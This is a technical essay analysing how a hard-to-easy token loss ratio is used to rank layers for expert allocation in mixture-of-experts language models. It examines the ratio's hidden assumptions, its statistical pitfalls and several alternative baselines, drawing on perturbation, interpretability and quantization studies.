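In trained transformers too, a valid bound can lie far above the network's usual behaviour. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited transformers' weights during training, which let them calculate a bound for the whole network from the bounds of its parts. Their 145-million-parameter model had a bound of $10^{264}$ when it matched the accuracy of an ordinary model. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. They conclude that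 their model operates far from the worst case.

Sun and colleagues' analysis of pre-norm models showed that the bound doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of remaining layers, although Hu and colleagues infer that it does. The appendix's step from the bound to the scores has a more important problem.

The appendix uses the symbol $\beta_l$ for the product of the factors. It then introduces two hypotheses:

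$$S_l(D_{\text{easy}}) \approx \beta_l\, c, \qquad S_l(D_{\text{hard}}) \approx \beta_l\, \kappa_l.$$

Here $c$ is a small constant that stands for how much easy tokens rely on any layer, and $\kappa_l$ stands for how much hard tokens rely on layer $l$. (The appendix writes $\epsilon$ for $c$, although this is not the 0.000001 in the denominator of $R_l$.)

These equations are assumptions that do not follow from the earlier lines. $\beta_l$ was originally an upper bound on how much the later layers could enlarge the gradient, but these equations use it as the factor by which those layers multiply the score. Even the gradient's actual length would not determine the score, which depends on the inner product of the gradient and the layer's output, so a long gradient at right angles to the output gives a score of about zero.

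Treating the bound as an actual factor also hides differences between tokens. The bound covers the worst case for all inputs, so it is the same for hard and easy tokens. The Jacobians in the exact formula vary from token to token because they depend on the activations. The gradient at the last layer, $\nabla_{h_L}\mathcal{L}$, also varies, and it does not appear separately in the two hypotheses.

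The final line divides one hypothesis by the other:

$$R_l \approx \frac{\beta_l\, \kappa_l}{\beta_l\, c} = \frac{\kappa_l}{c}.$$

Hu and colleagues write that the derivation proves $R_l$ is proportional to the hard tokens' true reliance on knowledge, whatever the layer's depth. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the two hypotheses, which already assume that both groups share the same depth factor and that easy tokens rely equally on every layer.

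$\beta_l$ cancels if it is the same for both groups, whether it grows with the number of remaining layers, shrinks or varies irregularly. The cancellation therefore doesn't depend on the exponential bound, and the ratio can be useful even in a network where errors don't cascade. If later layers absorb errors, raw scores understate what early layers contribute, and the ratio corrects that too under the same assumptions.

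The hypotheses are also stricter than they need to be. If the depth factor for hard tokens were three times the factor for easy tokens at every layer, all the ratios would triple but keep their order. The number of experts per layer would not change either, because the rule divides each ratio by the sum of all the ratios. The ratios give the wrong relative sizes only if the proportion between the two factors, or the easy tokens' reliance, differs from layer to layer.

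### Target, control and logarithms

Hard and easy tokens are one choice of conditions among many. The general form is

$$R_l = \frac{S_l(\text{target})}{S_l(\text{control})},$$

where the experimenter disturbs the same layer in the same way under both conditions. The control could also be a different task, for example.

Unlike some other normalisations, dividing by the control keeps the layers comparable. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* divides the attention head scores in each layer by their $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. This removes any factor that all the heads in a layer share, including downstream gain. But it also gives every layer's scores the same norm, so a layer that contributes a great deal to the task no longer stands out from one that contributes little.

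The ratio is equivalent to a difference of logarithms:

$$\ln R_l = \ln S_l(\text{target}) - \ln S_l(\text{control}).$$

If a score is the product $\beta_l\,\kappa_l$, its logarithm is $\ln \beta_l + \ln \kappa_l$. The baseline's logarithm contains the same depth term, so subtracting it from the score's logarithm removes the depth effect. In the two-layer example, the difference is 0.69 for layer 2 and 1.61 for layer 30, so layer 30 still ranks first. Logarithms require positive scores, but a signed average can be zero or negative.

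The logarithmic form is convenient for averaging repeated measurements. Suppose a layer has a ratio of 4 on one sample of text and 0.25 on another. The average ratio is 2.1, so the layer appears to matter more for the target. The average logarithm is zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1, because the two opposite results get equal weight.

Subtracting the raw scores without taking logarithms leaves the depth factor in. In the example, the differences are nearly equal, at $0.086 - 0.043 = 0.043$ for layer 2 and $0.055 - 0.011 = 0.044$ for layer 30. Under the two hypotheses, the difference is $\beta_l(\kappa_l - c)$, which still contains the gain. Plain subtraction corrects for an effect that adds the same amount to both scores, such as a constant measurement error.

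## What must be true for the ratio to work?

Dividing the hard score by the easy score cancels any factor they share, but the result shows how much hard tokens rely on each layer only if several other conditions hold. Hu and colleagues hypothesize two of these conditions, that easy tokens rely equally on every layer and that later layers enlarge disturbances equally for both groups of tokens. The ratio also depends on how the loss responds to an error, how the experimenter picks the tokens, how precisely 100 tokens determine a score, and which vector the experimenter scales.

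### Easy tokens rely equally on every layer

In an invented example, hard tokens rely equally on an early layer and a late layer, with a strength of 1, while easy tokens rely on the early layer with a strength of 0.5 and on the late one with a strength of 0.1. Whatever the gains are, the ratios are 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.1 = 10, so the late layer looks five times as important for rare knowledge. If the two layers normally run 16 experts between them, the budget rule gives 3 to the early layer and 13 to the late one. This difference comes entirely from easy tokens' greater reliance on the early layer.

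This failure is likely given Hu and colleagues' own account of the model. They describe shallow layers as "syntax-dominant" and want to move experts away from them. They also use easy tokens to represent syntax. If both descriptions are right, easy tokens rely more on shallow layers than on deep ones, and $c$, which the derivation treats as constant, varies.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied how early a model's final prediction can be read from its layers. They used TunedLens, a set of small trained maps that turn the vectors after each layer into a prediction of the next token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. One-token answers to factual questions first became the top prediction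 at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B.

Tokens in factual answers can also be easy to predict. In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became Pythia-6.9B's top prediction at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" may have a low enough loss to count as an easy token. The easy group therefore probably mixes tokens that take different numbers of layers to predict, and its average reliance on each layer depends on the mix.

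There are two reasons not to read these depths as measurements of reliance. First, "the" may come top at layer 5 because the model guesses it almost everywhere at that depth. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, and about 80 per cent of those guesses differed from the final layer's predictions. Second, a word that is readable at layer 5 still passes through the remaining blocks, so a disturbance at layer 25 could change the prediction. The results make equal reliance doubtful, but they don't measure how unequal it is.

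*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) gives weaker evidence in the same direction. It sorts token vectors into attracting and repelling ones. In early layers, this property correlates at up to 0.8 with whether the token is a function word or a content word, and the correlation declines in deeper layers. This fits the older view that early layers process syntax, but it concerns the input word, while "hard" and "easy" refer to the word the model has to predict.

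Measuring the gain separately would test the assumption. In the earlier example, gains of 4.3 and 1.1 fully explained the easy scores of 0.043 for layer 2 and 0.011 for layer 30. But suppose an experimenter injected noise after layer 2 and it grew by a factor of only 1.3. The easy tokens' reliance would then be 0.033 for layer 2 and 0.010 for layer 30, and the ratio would understate layer 2's importance for hard tokens by a factor of about three. The ratio would still correctly describe how much more heavily hard tokens rely on a layer than easy tokens do, but an engineer couldn't use it to determine which layers hard tokens can do without.

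### Both groups have the same gain

A larger gain for hard tokens does no harm if it is larger by the same factor at every layer, but it distorts the ratio if the difference builds up over the remaining layers. Suppose each later layer enlarges a disturbance by 5 per cent on hard tokens and by 3 per cent on easy ones. With 30 layers to go, a disturbance grows by a factor of 4.3 on hard tokens and 2.4 on easy ones, so the early layer's ratio is 1.8 times too high. With two layers to go, the factors are 1.10 and 1.06, and the ratio is only 4 per cent too high. The early layer would therefore have a 1.7-fold advantage over the late layer that has nothing to do with knowledge. If easy tokens had the higher growth rate, the late layer would have the same advantage.

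Gains vary with the input. *Later Is Better* (2026) measured amplification in DeiT-S, an image classifier with 12 transformer layers, on clean photographs and on photographs with several kinds of artificial damage. Early layers had much higher amplification than late ones in every condition, but the profile was flattest for clean images. Damaged photographs differ from hard tokens, but the result shows that one trained network can have different gain profiles for different inputs, which is enough to stop the gain from cancelling.

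The direction of the disturbance matters too. When an experimenter scales a layer's output by 1.1, the disturbance is a tenth of that output, so its direction varies from token to token. Later layers may stretch the directions typical of hard tokens more than those typical of easy ones. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about rounding errors. The same rounded weights produce different errors on different tasks, and a small error can do significant harm if it lines up with the activations a task uses, while a larger one may do little.

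Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, show that the length of an error can be a very poor predictor of its effect. For each prompt, they took the token vectors leaving one block and rescaled the main directions in which those vectors differ from one another, without rotating the directions. They then measured how strongly the first token became an attention sink in later blocks, meaning that it attracted a large share of the attention.

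In GPT-OSS, an open mixture-of-experts model, they made an edit of 2.5 per cent after layer 10 and compared it with the opposite edit of the same size. The average sink strength in layers 11, 13 and 15 differed by 0.056, and the difference had the same sign on all 30 prompts. They then made the edit one or two layers earlier and compared what arrived at layer 10 with the direct edit. They did the same in Qwen2.5, with layer 1 as the point of comparison:

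| Model | Earlier edit made after | Size on arrival | Size of direct edit | Cosine with direct edit | Intended component kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Layer 9 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.81 | About 100% |
| GPT-OSS | Layer 8 | 3.5% | 2.5% | 0.65 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 | Layer 0 | 2.84% | 2.51% | 0.18 | 24% |

All three earlier edits arrived larger than the direct edit, so from a gain based on length, we would expect at least as strong an effect. But in GPT-OSS, the effect on the sink at layer 11 shrank sharply or changed sign. The intervening blocks had rotated the error, by about 50 degrees for the edit after layer 8. In Qwen2.5, a single block rotated it by about 80 degrees.

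This is an argument against describing the later layers by a single number $\beta_l$, as the derivation of the ratio does. The argument is limited because sink strength is a much narrower measure than the loss, and an error that no longer affects the sink may still damage the prediction. Random edits of the same size produced differences between −0.055 and 0.055 in 95 per cent of cases, so even the direct edit's effect is only just distinguishable from chance. Yang and Song also present their measurements of how the edits propagate as an explanation of the effect, not as a separate test of its significance.

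Early layers may rotate vectors more than late layers do. Jaca and colleagues cite an analysis of full-size language models in which the Jacobians of early layers mainly rotate vectors, while those of late layers are close to symmetric. A disturbance from an early layer would then arrive with a different length and a less predictable direction.

To test whether the gain cancels, an experimenter can follow the actual disturbance, a tenth of the layer's output, from each layer to the last block, separately for hard and easy tokens. If the gain for hard tokens divided by the gain for easy tokens is about the same at all depths, the growth in the error's length cancels in the ratio. Comparing the errors' directions at the last block is harder because the two groups contain different tokens, but the experimenter can at least check whether errors from different layers do similar damage to the prediction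 when they have the same length there.

### Both losses respond in the same order

A small error can change the loss in proportion to its size or in proportion to the square of its size. Suppose that a disturbance of size $\delta$ reaches the output with size $\beta_l\delta$. Expanding the change in loss to second order gives

$$\Delta\ell \approx a\,\beta_l\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, b\,\beta_l^2\delta^2,$$

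where $a$ is the average slope of the loss in the direction of the error and $b$ is its average curvature. If the first term dominates for both groups, dividing one score by the other cancels $\beta_l\delta$. If the second term dominates for both, it cancels $\beta_l^2\delta^2$. But if the first term dominates for hard tokens and the second for easy tokens, the ratio is

$$R_l \approx \frac{a_{\text{hard}}\,\beta_l\delta}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,b_{\text{easy}}\,\beta_l^2\delta^2} = \frac{2\,a_{\text{hard}}}{b_{\text{easy}}\,\beta_l\,\delta}.$$

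One factor of the gain remains in the denominator. If the gain is 4 from an early layer and 1 from a late one, and the layers are otherwise the same, the late layer's ratio is four times as high. The correction would have turned a bias towards early layers into an equally large bias towards late ones, which would look just like the result Hu and colleagues expected.

None of the sources makes this argument about the ratio, but the shape of the loss gives a reason to take it seriously. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct token and $m$ its margin, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, and a change $\Delta m$ in the margin changes it by approximately

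$$\Delta\ell \approx -(1-p)\,\Delta m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta m)^2.$$

For a hard token with $p = 0.001$, the squared term is negligible and the loss rises by as much as the margin falls. For an easy token with $p$ close to 1, the factor $1-p$ makes both terms small, but the squared term is no longer small compared with the first. If a disturbance raises the margin on some tokens and lowers it on others, the first term largely cancels in the average, but the squared term does not.

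An invented example shows the effect. A disturbance at a late layer lowers the margin by 0.001 on average, while the typical change on a single token, up or down, is 0.1. A disturbance at an early layer has four times as large an effect in both respects, purely because of its gain. All of this is the same for hard tokens with $p = 0.001$ and easy tokens with $p = 0.99$. The scores are then:

| | Early layer | Late layer |
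|---|---|---|
| Hard score | 0.0041 | 0.0010 |
| Easy score | 0.00083 | 0.00006 |
| Ratio | 5 | 17 |

The two layers differ only in gain, yet the late one has more than three times the ratio.

Training should produce this near-cancellation. Scaling a block's contribution by 1.1 is the same as scaling the weights of its last matrix, or of the last matrix in every expert, by 1.1. Training adjusts those weights until small changes no longer lower the average loss, so the first-order effect of scaling should be close to zero over all the training text. Scaling may still have a first-order effect on the loss of the hard tokens, but then it must have one with the opposite sign on the other tokens.

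The curvature can come from the last step, from margin to loss, which is curved even if the network passes errors on in exact proportion to the disturbance. Errors were nearly proportional in most of the language models that Jaca and colleagues and Tarawneh tested. Pythia-70M was an exception, with a gain 1.87 times as high at 0.2 per cent noise as at 1 per cent.

A simple test for this problem is to repeat the measurement with $\delta = 0.05$ instead of 0.1, which halves a first-order score and reduces a second-order score to a quarter. If scores scale differently with $\delta$ between the two groups, or between layers within a group, the ratios depend on $\delta$ and on the gain. KL divergence avoids the mismatch because, for small errors, it rises with the square of the error on every token. Dividing one group's KL divergence by the other's would then cancel $\beta_l^2$, provided the gain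 is the same for both groups.

### Choosing tokens by their loss does no harm

The loss on a hard token can fall much further than the loss on an easy one. If a disturbance happens to raise the correct token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002, the loss falls by 0.69. A token with a probability of 0.999 has a loss of only 0.001, so no disturbance can lower it by more than that. A few chance improvements among the 100 hard tokens can therefore cancel a lot of damage to the others.

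The token at a given position in a text can even be easy or hard depending on which word comes next. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and scaling a layer changes these to 0.88 and 0.12. The loss then rises by 0.022 if the likely word comes next and falls by 0.18 if the unlikely one does. Over many such positions, with the likely words in the easy group and the unlikely words in the hard group, the ratio would be about −8. The model does the same computation whichever word comes next, so the ratio cannot be evidence about knowledge. The ratio is also negative when a disturbance makes the model more confident. Changing the probabilities to 0.92 and 0.08, for example, raises the loss on the unlikely word and lowers it on the likely one.

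Selecting tokens by their loss also biases the scores. Some tokens have a high loss because nobody could predict them, and others because the model made an unusually bad guess. Changing the model slightly tends to undo some of the bad guesses, just as students with the lowest marks on one test tend to do a little better on the next. Some easy tokens have a low loss because the model guessed luckily, and the same change tends to raise their loss. Selection therefore lowers the hard score and raises the easy score. This bias is probably larger where the change has more effect, so if later layers amplify errors, it would be largest for early layers.

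Hu and colleagues' results include disturbances that help hard tokens. They removed experts one at a time and plotted the effect for layer 22 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They marked some experts as harmful because the average loss on hard tokens fell without them. Some of these experts may really be harmful, but choosing tokens by their loss would make some experts look harmful even if none were.

Yoon, Wang and colleagues, in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give another reason to expect improvements. They compared the experts that a mixture-of-experts model chose for a token with other sets that need the same amount of computation. The router's preferences matched each set's usefulness well on tokens that the model predicted confidently, but this agreement depended strongly on the token. Where the usual choice is no better than the alternatives, a disturbance that makes later routers switch experts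 is about as likely to help as to hurt.

An experimenter can avoid most of this selection effect by choosing tokens without looking at the tested model's loss. They can compare names and dates in factual sentences with function words such as "of" and "the", or use a second model of similar ability to pick the hard and easy tokens. Using a second model only weakens the effect, because its unlucky guesses will partly coincide with the first model's, especially if they trained on similar text.

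KL divergence solves the problem of the position with two continuations because it doesn't depend on which word follows. If the probabilities of the two words change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is 0.002 in either case. This also means that a layer that supplies the right fact can score the same as one that supplies a confident mistake.

### The easy score is large enough to measure

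Easy scores are small because easy tokens start with little loss. On a token with a probability of 0.999, a disturbance that increases the loss by half adds only 0.0005. Dividing by such a small number is risky when it is estimated from 100 tokens.

Suppose a layer has a hard score of 0.020 and an easy score of 0.0005, with a standard error of 0.0004 on the easy score. The ratio is 40. If the true easy score is one standard error higher, the ratio is 22, and if it is one standard error lower, the ratio is 200. If it is two standard errors lower, the easy score is −0.0003 and the ratio is −67.

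These errors do not average out in a ranking. Even if all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B had the same true ratio, some easy scores would come out too low by chance. The layers with those scores would rank highest, and the budget rule would give them the most experts.

The rule fails when ratios are negative. If three layers that normally run 8 experts each have ratios of 40, 2 and −67, the ratios add up to −25, and the rule assigns −38 experts to the first layer, −2 to the second and 64 to the third. If both of a layer's scores are negative, its ratio is positive and looks normal, even though scaling the layer lowered the loss on both groups. Hu and colleagues describe no rule for either case. Negative scores should not be rare, because training drives the average first-order effect of scaling close to zero, so if scaling raises the loss on some tokens, it must lower it on others.

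The numerator can be noisy too. If the change in loss on individual hard tokens has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 100 of them has a standard error of 0.01, which is half the hard score in this example.

Using more tokens makes the ratio more reliable. With 10,000 easy tokens instead of 100, the standard error in the example falls to 0.00004 and the range of ratios narrows to between 37 and 43. If each group holds 10 per cent of the tokens, this requires a sample of 100,000 tokens, which the model has to process once undisturbed and once with each layer disturbed. That is a reasonable amount of computation, since an engineer does it only once per model. Resampling whole documents rather than single tokens gives a realistic range for each ratio, because neighbouring tokens tend to be similarly difficult.

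Adding a larger constant to the denominator than Hu and colleagues' 0.000001 also makes the ratios more stable, but it weakens the correction for depth. In the earlier two-layer example, a constant of 0.01 gives ratios of 1.6 for layer 2 and 2.6 for layer 30, so layer 30 still ranks first. With a constant of 0.1, the ratios are 0.60 and 0.50, and layer 2 ranks first again. As the constant grows, the ranking approaches the uncorrected ranking of the hard scores, which still includes the depth effect.

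### The scaling disturbs the layer

It is unclear whether Hu and colleagues scaled the whole residual stream or only what the layer adds to it. Anyone who wants to use their scores should check their published code to see which vector it multiplies by 1.1.

In a pre-norm model, later normalisation removes much of the effect of scaling the whole stream. What remains is that the outputs of later blocks become a smaller part of the final stream. How much this turns the final stream depends on how much the later blocks add. Suppose their combined output is at right angles to the stream at layer $l$, and, as a simplification, that it stays the same when the experimenter scales the stream by 1.1:

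| Length of the later blocks' combined output, relative to the stream at layer $l$ | Turn of the final stream |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.6° |
| Equal | 2.7° |
| One tenth | 0.5° |
| Zero (last layer) | 0° |

The disturbance is largest at the depth where the stream and the later outputs have equal lengths, and it shrinks towards both ends of the network. Raw scores could therefore peak in the middle even if no layer had a special role.

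Dividing by the easy score may cancel this pattern, but it can't correct a hard score that is high at the wrong layers. Suppose block 20 supplies a fact that a hard token needs. Scaling up the stream after block 10 makes block 20's contribution relatively smaller and raises the loss. Scaling it up after block 20 enlarges the fact along with the rest of the stream. The layers before block 20 would therefore get high hard scores, but block 20 would not.

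Readers can use the last layer's scores to check whether the whole stream was scaled, even without the code. If it was, both scores should be zero apart from rounding errors, and the layer's ratio is either close to zero or one rounding error divided by another. If the scores are clearly positive, the scaling must have affected only part of the stream.

The remedy is to scale the weighted sum of the experts' outputs before the model adds it to the residual stream. That sum is also the relevant quantity for deciding how many experts a layer should run. Measuring how much the whole block matters would also require scaling the output of its attention part.

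Even then, the disturbance varies with depth, because block outputs tend to shrink relative to the growing stream. According to *Transforming Rank* (2026), the stream in GPT-2 grows faster with trained weights than with random ones. If block outputs fall from a fifth of the stream's length early in the network to a fiftieth near the end, scaling one block's output by 1.1 disturbs the stream by 2 per cent early on and 0.2 per cent near the end.

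This tenfold difference cancels in the ratio if both losses change in proportion to the same power of the disturbance. If the loss on hard tokens changes in proportion to the disturbance and the loss on easy tokens in proportion to its square, the tenfold difference multiplies the late layer's ratio by ten, on top of any bias from the gain. Scaling the disturbance separately for each layer, so that it is always the same fraction of the stream, would remove this part of the bias.

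## What other baselines can be used?

The hard-to-easy ratio compares two groups of tokens at the same layer. Researchers can also compare a disturbance with a random one, divide a score by a measured gain, or use a set of random parameters as a control. Each baseline removes a different part of the score, so the choice depends on the research question.

### Equal relative size at the start

One control is to use relative perturbations at every layer. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Visual Conventions*, applied them to the weights of FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. They wanted to find the layers where random changes would make the images most unusual. To each attention matrix $W$ in a layer they added

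$$\Delta W = (\gamma - 1)\,W + \rho\,\|W\|_F\, \frac{G}{\|G\|_F}.$$

Here $G$ is a matrix of Gaussian noise, $\gamma$ is a random number between 0.9 and 1.1, and $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is the relative change in the model's prediction $y$, divided by the noise level $\rho$:

$$S_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\tilde y_l - y\|}{\rho\,\|y\|}\right].$$

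Dividing by $\rho$ does not affect the ranking, because $\rho$ is the same for every layer. The factor $\|W\|_F$ scales the noise to each layer's weights, so it can change the ranking.

Equal relative noise in the weights does not guarantee equal relative errors in the residual stream. For an input $x$ with $d$ entries, noise of relative size $\rho$ in a matrix $W$ changes its output by about $\rho\,\|W\|_F\,\|x\|/\sqrt d$. If training has aligned $W$ with its usual inputs, $Wx$ is longer than it would be for a random input, so the same change is a smaller fraction of it. Noise on block outputs has the same limitation, because equal relative errors in the stream require noise scaled to the stream. Feng and colleagues also used $\rho = 1.5$, which makes the noise larger than the weights, so their ranking may not hold for small errors.

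Even when disturbances start at the same size, the sensitivity score still includes how much later layers amplify them. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared two disturbances of length 5.0, one that rotated the activation vectors and one that changed their length. By the final layer, the first had grown to 123.8 and the second to 38.9. Some of this growth may reflect growth in the residual stream itself, but that can't explain the threefold difference, because both disturbances passed through the same layers.

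Equal relative size would be enough by itself if relative errors had the same effect wherever they entered, as Tarawneh's growth law assumes. *Echo* (2026), a paper on compressing the data that processors exchange while running a language model, cites a finding that small errors grow with depth at the same rate as the stream. But it also constructs an amplifying network to show that this isn't guaranteed. The assumption fails in LLaMA-2-7B, where relative errors from early layers grew and those from later layers shrank.

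### Random directions of the same length

A random-direction control compares a meaningful disturbance with random ones of the same length at the same layer. For a unit vector $v$ and a length $\epsilon$, the score is

$$R_l(v) = \frac{S_l(\epsilon v)}{\mathbb{E}_u\,[S_l(\epsilon u)]},$$

where $u$ is a random unit vector. Both disturbances are the same fraction of the stream and pass through the same later layers, so the scale of the stream and the average gain cancel. What remains is the extra response to $v$, including any extra gain for that direction.

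Much of the work on this control comes from research on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use them to look for the concepts a model represents. Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction, which made the reconstruction errors seem pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) re-examined this puzzling result in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*.

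Lee and Heimersheim suspected the control. They disturbed the stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 small on about two million tokens of web text and compared several kinds of random direction:

| Control | How to construct the direction |
|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw it at random, with every direction equally likely |
| Difference | Go from the original activation towards another activation |
| Mixture | Subtract one activation from another, using neither the original nor its negative |

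A difference or a mixture could use real activations, or random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Covariance describes how much the activations vary in each direction.

Differences raised the KL divergence more than mixtures did. A difference subtracts part of the original activation, so it removes information the model was using. This makes it an unfairly strong control for a direction that doesn't remove such information. In an earlier study, Heimersheim and Mendel used differences and found that real activations gave more sensitive directions than covariance-matched ones. With mixtures, that gap nearly disappeared.

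Isotropic directions are too weak. Suppose only 50 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions affect the prediction at some layer. An isotropic vector has about 6.5 per cent of its squared length in those dimensions. If a covariance-matched vector has 80 per cent there, its KL divergence is about 12 times as high. At a layer where 400 dimensions affect the prediction, the same 80 per cent share makes it only about 1.5 times as high. Switching controls would then change the ratio of the two layers' scores by a factor of about eight.

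The reconstruction errors no longer looked pathological when compared with the mixture controls, although the results varied considerably by layer. At layer 6, the errors and the covariance-matched mixtures had nearly the same effect.

It is still unclear which control is fair. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of its norm. If part of an error lies along the activation, a mixture is too weak a control for it. An experimenter can check this by measuring the cosine between the error and the activation, then give the random vectors the same cosine with the activation.

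Matching a few statistics of real activations may not be enough either. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from autoencoder directions and gave them some of the statistical and geometric properties of real ones. These artificial activations resembled real ones more closely, but lacked the plateaus of low sensitivity that surround real activations.

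Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later built control directions by averaging differences between unrelated texts, so that the controls matched concept directions in everything but meaning. They had first tried to use the response to isotropic noise to set a single threshold for all directions, but abandoned this because the directions' sensitivities, measured by KL divergence, differed by a factor of up to about 70. One random direction is therefore a poor baseline. Experimenters need to use many and should report how widely the directions' sensitivities vary.

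An experimenter could rank layers with this control by using each layer's own output as $v$, scaled to a fixed fraction of the stream. A high ratio would mean the later network responds unusually strongly to what the layer writes. But the ratio would no longer depend on how much the layer writes, so a layer with a tiny output could rank first.

### Dividing by a measured gain

If the depth effect comes from downstream gain, an experimenter can measure the gain and divide by it:

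$$R_l = \frac{S_l}{g_l^{\,p}}.$$

The exponent $p$ is 1 if the score rises in proportion to the error and 2 if it rises with the square of the error, as KL divergence does for small errors. Using the wrong exponent can reverse a ranking. Suppose removing an early block causes a divergence of 0.16 and removing a late one causes 0.04, with gains of 3 and 1. Dividing by the gain gives 0.053 and 0.04, so the early block still ranks first, but dividing by the square of the gain gives 0.018 and 0.04, which puts the late block first.

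The score and the gain have to come from different disturbances. If both come from the same noise, dividing the score by the gain leaves only the size of the noise the experimenter chose. It is more useful to divide the effect of removing a block by the gain for random noise. This cancels the average growth over the later layers, but keeps the size of the block's contribution and any difference between its gain and the gain for noise.

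The drift ratio is one possible $g_l$. Another is a norm of $M_l = J_L \cdots J_{l+1}$, the product of the later Jacobians. The ordinary norm $\|M_l\|$ is a worst case, so dividing by it can overcorrect early layers. For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the root-mean-square gain is

$$g_l = \frac{\|M_l\|_F}{\sqrt d}.$$

The gain has to come from the same data as the score. *Later Is Better* points out that if changing the data multiplies every later layer's norm by $1+\epsilon$, the product of those norms grows by a factor of $(1+\epsilon)^{L-l}$. With 12 layers and a 5 per cent increase, this factor is 1.71 for layer 1 and 1.05 for layer 11. The actual gain may change less, because it also depends on how the layers' directions line up.

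The gain in the length of hidden vectors may also be the wrong quantity to measure. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compared runs of language models with and without a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The two runs would agree in exact arithmetic, but they round differently in FP16. In LLaMA-2, the distance between the runs' hidden vectors jumped from 3.45 at layer 0 to 362 at layer 1. In Gemma, it stayed between 1.0 and 1.4 at every layer, yet Gemma had the largest KL divergence at the output.

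These figures need some caution. The cosine similarity between LLaMA-2's two runs was already 0.49 at layer 0, far lower than expected from rounding in a single layer, so the runs may have differed in some other way. Lengths are also hard to compare between models whose streams differ in scale. Still, in Yang and Song's attention-sink experiments, edits that were longer on arrival also had less effect, because later blocks had rotated them. Measuring the gain at the output with KL divergence avoids some of this problem, and the random-direction control then serves as the correction.

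### Only the error made locally

A fourth option is to measure a layer's error before any later layer acts on it. Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026), in *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, start from a network of linear layers. Let $x_l$ be the original output of layer $l$, $x'_l$ the output of the quantized network, and $W_l$ and $W'_l$ the original and rounded weights. The error is then exactly

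$$x_l - x'_l = W_l\,(x_{l-1} - x'_{l-1}) + (W_l - W'_l)\,x'_{l-1}.$$

The first term is the error inherited from earlier layers, and the second is the new error that rounding layer $l$ creates. Houache and colleagues score only the second, using the original inputs so that the score does not depend on how other layers are rounded:

$$P_l(x) = \|(W_l - W'_l)\,x_{l-1}\|.$$

They sum this over the layers in a block and average it over a set of sample images. They then add about 4.5 standard deviations, which penalises blocks whose error varies a lot from image to image. Every block starts at the highest precision, and the algorithm repeatedly lowers the precision of the block whose score rises least per bit saved.

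This score excludes inherited errors and downstream gain, so it doesn't measure whether the later network enlarges the new error, absorbs it or is insensitive to its direction. In *A Practical Mixed Precision Algorithm for Post-Training Quantization*, Pandey, Nagel and colleagues (2023) include these downstream effects. They quantize one part of a network at a time and measure the signal-to-noise ratio at the final output, in decibels.

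The local score did better than an output score at every budget that Houache and colleagues report for DRUNet, a network that removes noise from images, even though the local score leaves out the gain, which should matter when the aim is to limit damage at the output. The reason may have little to do with the gain. Removing one bit quadruples the squared rounding error, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by about 6 decibels in almost any block, sensitive or not. If Houache and colleagues fed decibels into their allocation rule, the differences between blocks would largely vanish and the rule would mostly pick the biggest blocks.

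CLADO, a stronger competitor, estimates how pairs of layers jointly affect the loss. At an average of 4 bits per weight, the two methods produced images of almost the same quality, 34.40 decibels for the local score and 34.41 for CLADO, compared with 28.98 when every layer had 4 bits. So the local score was good enough for this network, as one would expect if the blocks' rounding errors differed much more than their gains. It was also much more robust to missing pixels. When Houache and colleagues blanked out about half the pixels in the sample images, the local score still gave 34.43 decibels, while CLADO's choice of bits gave only 27.82.

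*ViT-AdaLA* (2026) shows that small local errors don't guarantee a small error at the output, which is a reason not to rely on local errors everywhere. It replaced the attention in image transformers with an approximation that needs less computation. The errors of the separate layers added up to 0.35, but replacing the attention in all layers together gave an error of 2.28 at the output. *ViT-AdaLA* warns against treating the ratio of these numbers, about 6.4, as an amplification factor, because the two errors have different locations and scales.

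### A control task of matched difficulty

Factual tokens and function words differ in both the kind of knowledge involved and difficulty, so comparing them mixes the two effects. A matched control keeps the difficulty the same. To look for layers that supply facts, an experimenter could select names in factual sentences to which the model gives probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4, and compare them with words in a story in the same probability range. The result is again the target score divided by the control score.

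Matching addresses the problem of unequal response orders. If the correct token has a probability of 0.3, a change $\Delta m$ in its margin changes the loss by about

$$-0.7\,\Delta m + 0.105\,(\Delta m)^2,$$

whichever group the token is in. If a disturbance changes the margins of both groups equally, the scores are equal and the ratio is 1, however large the gain. With probabilities of 0.001 and 0.99, the ratio in the earlier example went from 5 to 17 because of the gain alone.

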